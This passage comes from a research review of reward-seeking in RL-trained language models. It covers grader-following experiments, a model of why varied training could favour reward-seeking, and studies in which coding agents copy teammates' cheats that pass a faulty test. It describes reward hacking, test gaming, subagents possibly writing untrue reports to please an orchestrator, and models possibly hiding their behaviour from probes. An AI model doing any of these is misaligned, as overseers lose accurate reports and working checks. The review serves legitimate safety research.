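The coding results can be explained without assuming that the model learned to please the grader. The "users" in the documents are programmers around the world, not the person who set the task, so a model that ignores their preferred quotation marks isn't disobeying anyone. Some of the documents also present the grader's preference as a sign of expertise, so a model could follow it because it has learned that good code looks that way. The honesty experiment is harder to explain this way because, in its documents, the company's leadership explicitly demands honesty, but the experiment compares only two checkpoints.

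Later checkpoints might also remember the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues found that neither these nor several other possible confounds adequately explained the rise.

Even if the model has a general aim, that aim may not be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are about as plausible as a desire for high reward on the current task. A model that wanted to do well in evaluations, for instance, would also follow the grader in these experiments, so the contrastive documents show whose preference a model follows but not why. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly looks like the product of a motive of this kind.

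The study also covers only one training run and mostly short tasks, so it is good evidence that these checkpoints became more sensitive to their grader but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning usually has this effect. Future models may also detect the implanted beliefs and hide their usual behaviour, which would make the method useless.

No one has measured reward-seeking in a trained team this way. In a team, a subagent might learn to please the orchestrator as well as the grader, because it writes its reports for the orchestrator and the grader may read only the final answer. It might then write reports that the orchestrator accepts, whether or not they are true. Researchers could test for this with documents in which the orchestrator and the developers want different things.

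### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to measure separately the training pressures that researchers have mostly discussed in words. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one such pressure, and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

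A related equation from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how a model's strategies collapse into one during training, helps to explain this hypothesis. In simplified form, the probability $p_i$ of a particular way of attempting a task changes in each training step by

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i f_i, \qquad f_i = \text{average over tasks of } \sum_j p_j K_{ij} A_j$$

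Here *η* is the learning rate and $A_j$ is the advantage of attempt *j*, which may belong to a different task. The factor $K_{ij}$ measures how much an update on attempt *j* carries over to attempt *i*. The equation resembles the replicator equation in evolutionary biology, where a type spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how well it does.

A trick that works in only one environment gains only from updates in that environment. A habit of asking what the grader wants can gain from updates everywhere. Suppose a developer can afford *N* rollouts, divided equally among *M* environments, and a fraction *κ* of what the model learns about the general habit in one environment carries over to each of the others. If both strategies are equally common and earn equal rewards, the general habit gets

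$$\frac{N/M + \kappa\,(N - N/M)}{N/M} = 1 + \kappa\,(M - 1)$$

times as much effective practice in each environment as the local trick. The next table uses invented values of 12,000 rollouts and *κ* = 0.1.

| Environments | Practice for a local trick | Practice for a general habit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,560 | 3.9 |
| 300 | 40 | 1,236 | 30.9 |

The ratio doesn't depend on the number of rollouts, but the fixed budget may leave the model too few to learn each local trick. With 300 environments, it gets only 40 rollouts per trick. If compute grew with the number of environments, it would get 4,000 per trick and could learn them all well.

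This example assumes that the general habit starts out as common as the trick, which is unlikely. Because of the factor $p_i$ in the equation, a rare strategy grows slowly at first. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can still win from a rare start if there are enough different environments. The number required rises roughly as a power law as reward-seeking starts out rarer.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, emphasises the same "rich-get-richer" effect. It examines how a model's habits before reinforcement learning influence which ones prevail.

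The strongest objection is that reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works everywhere. A reader of *Physics of RL* commented that arithmetic probably carries over well too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The habit of doing what the user asked also carries over. Where graders are accurate, this habit earns as much reward as reward-seeking does, so training on more varied environments would help both equally. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended. Such environments may be common, since General Reasoning had to repair 114 of Avalon-M1's environments. The share of environments with flawed graders could therefore matter as much as the total number of environments.

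Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on real training runs across different reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework could correctly explain how traits spread in these runs without predicting which trait would dominate in a larger one. To test the hypothesis about variety directly, a developer could train two copies of a model with equal compute, one on a few environments and one on many, and measure reward-seeking in both. The o3 checkpoints can't replace this experiment because they differ in the amount of training as well as its variety.

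### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a team, an agent can also start cheating because it has seen a teammate do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it and an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

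Teammates could read one another's code in a shared record, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, even if the program cheated. The rates in the next table are for GPT-5.6 Luna, which about four fifths of the agents used.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted code | 33% |
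| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a cheat they could see, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% in the second row came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

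Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no acceptance labels. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The figures for neighbours probably overstate how much one agent influences another, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random. If a problem is especially tempting, an agent and its neighbours may all cheat on it independently. The experiments in which Vaid controlled the record are stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

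One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

### Permission, method and what training might add

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, although the code was the same. The cheat may also give agents a method, since every honest program failed and the record showed a program that passed. This would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Both explanations fit the data and are probably partly true.

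Neither explanation requires reward-seeking. An agent that reads "code passing the visible tests is accepted" may conclude that whoever runs the system doesn't really mind special tricks. It would then be trying to do what that person wants but misjudging it. Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they taught a model about only one party. A clearer test would include a statement to agents that the automatic check accepts code that uses such tricks but the person in charge objects to it. The general rule against tricks already implies this objection, but the acceptance label may weaken that implication.

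The experiments also don't show an effect of training on a shared reward. Vaid used released models and never changed their weights, so the agents learned only from the text in their context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

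Training could turn this temporary imitation into a lasting habit. Suppose eight agents share a record and each has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. If those chances are independent, at least one agent cheats in 44% of rollouts, and its teammates may then copy it. If a flawed check rewards the cheat, a shared reward reinforces both the original cheat and the copying. Teams could then pick up cheating faster than single agents do. This risk is plausible, but Vaid did not test it and describes the lasting effect of accepted cheats as an open problem.

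The timing of a correction would matter too. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. During training, this would also help with the reward if the reward depends on the same tests.

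Researchers could find out what training adds by training two sets of teams on the same flawed checks and with the same shared reward, but giving only the first set a shared record. They could then test each agent alone, with no record to copy from. If agents from the first set cheated more, training would have made the imitation persist without the record. Researchers could then use the contrastive documents to tell whether those agents had learned a few tricks or to follow the grader.
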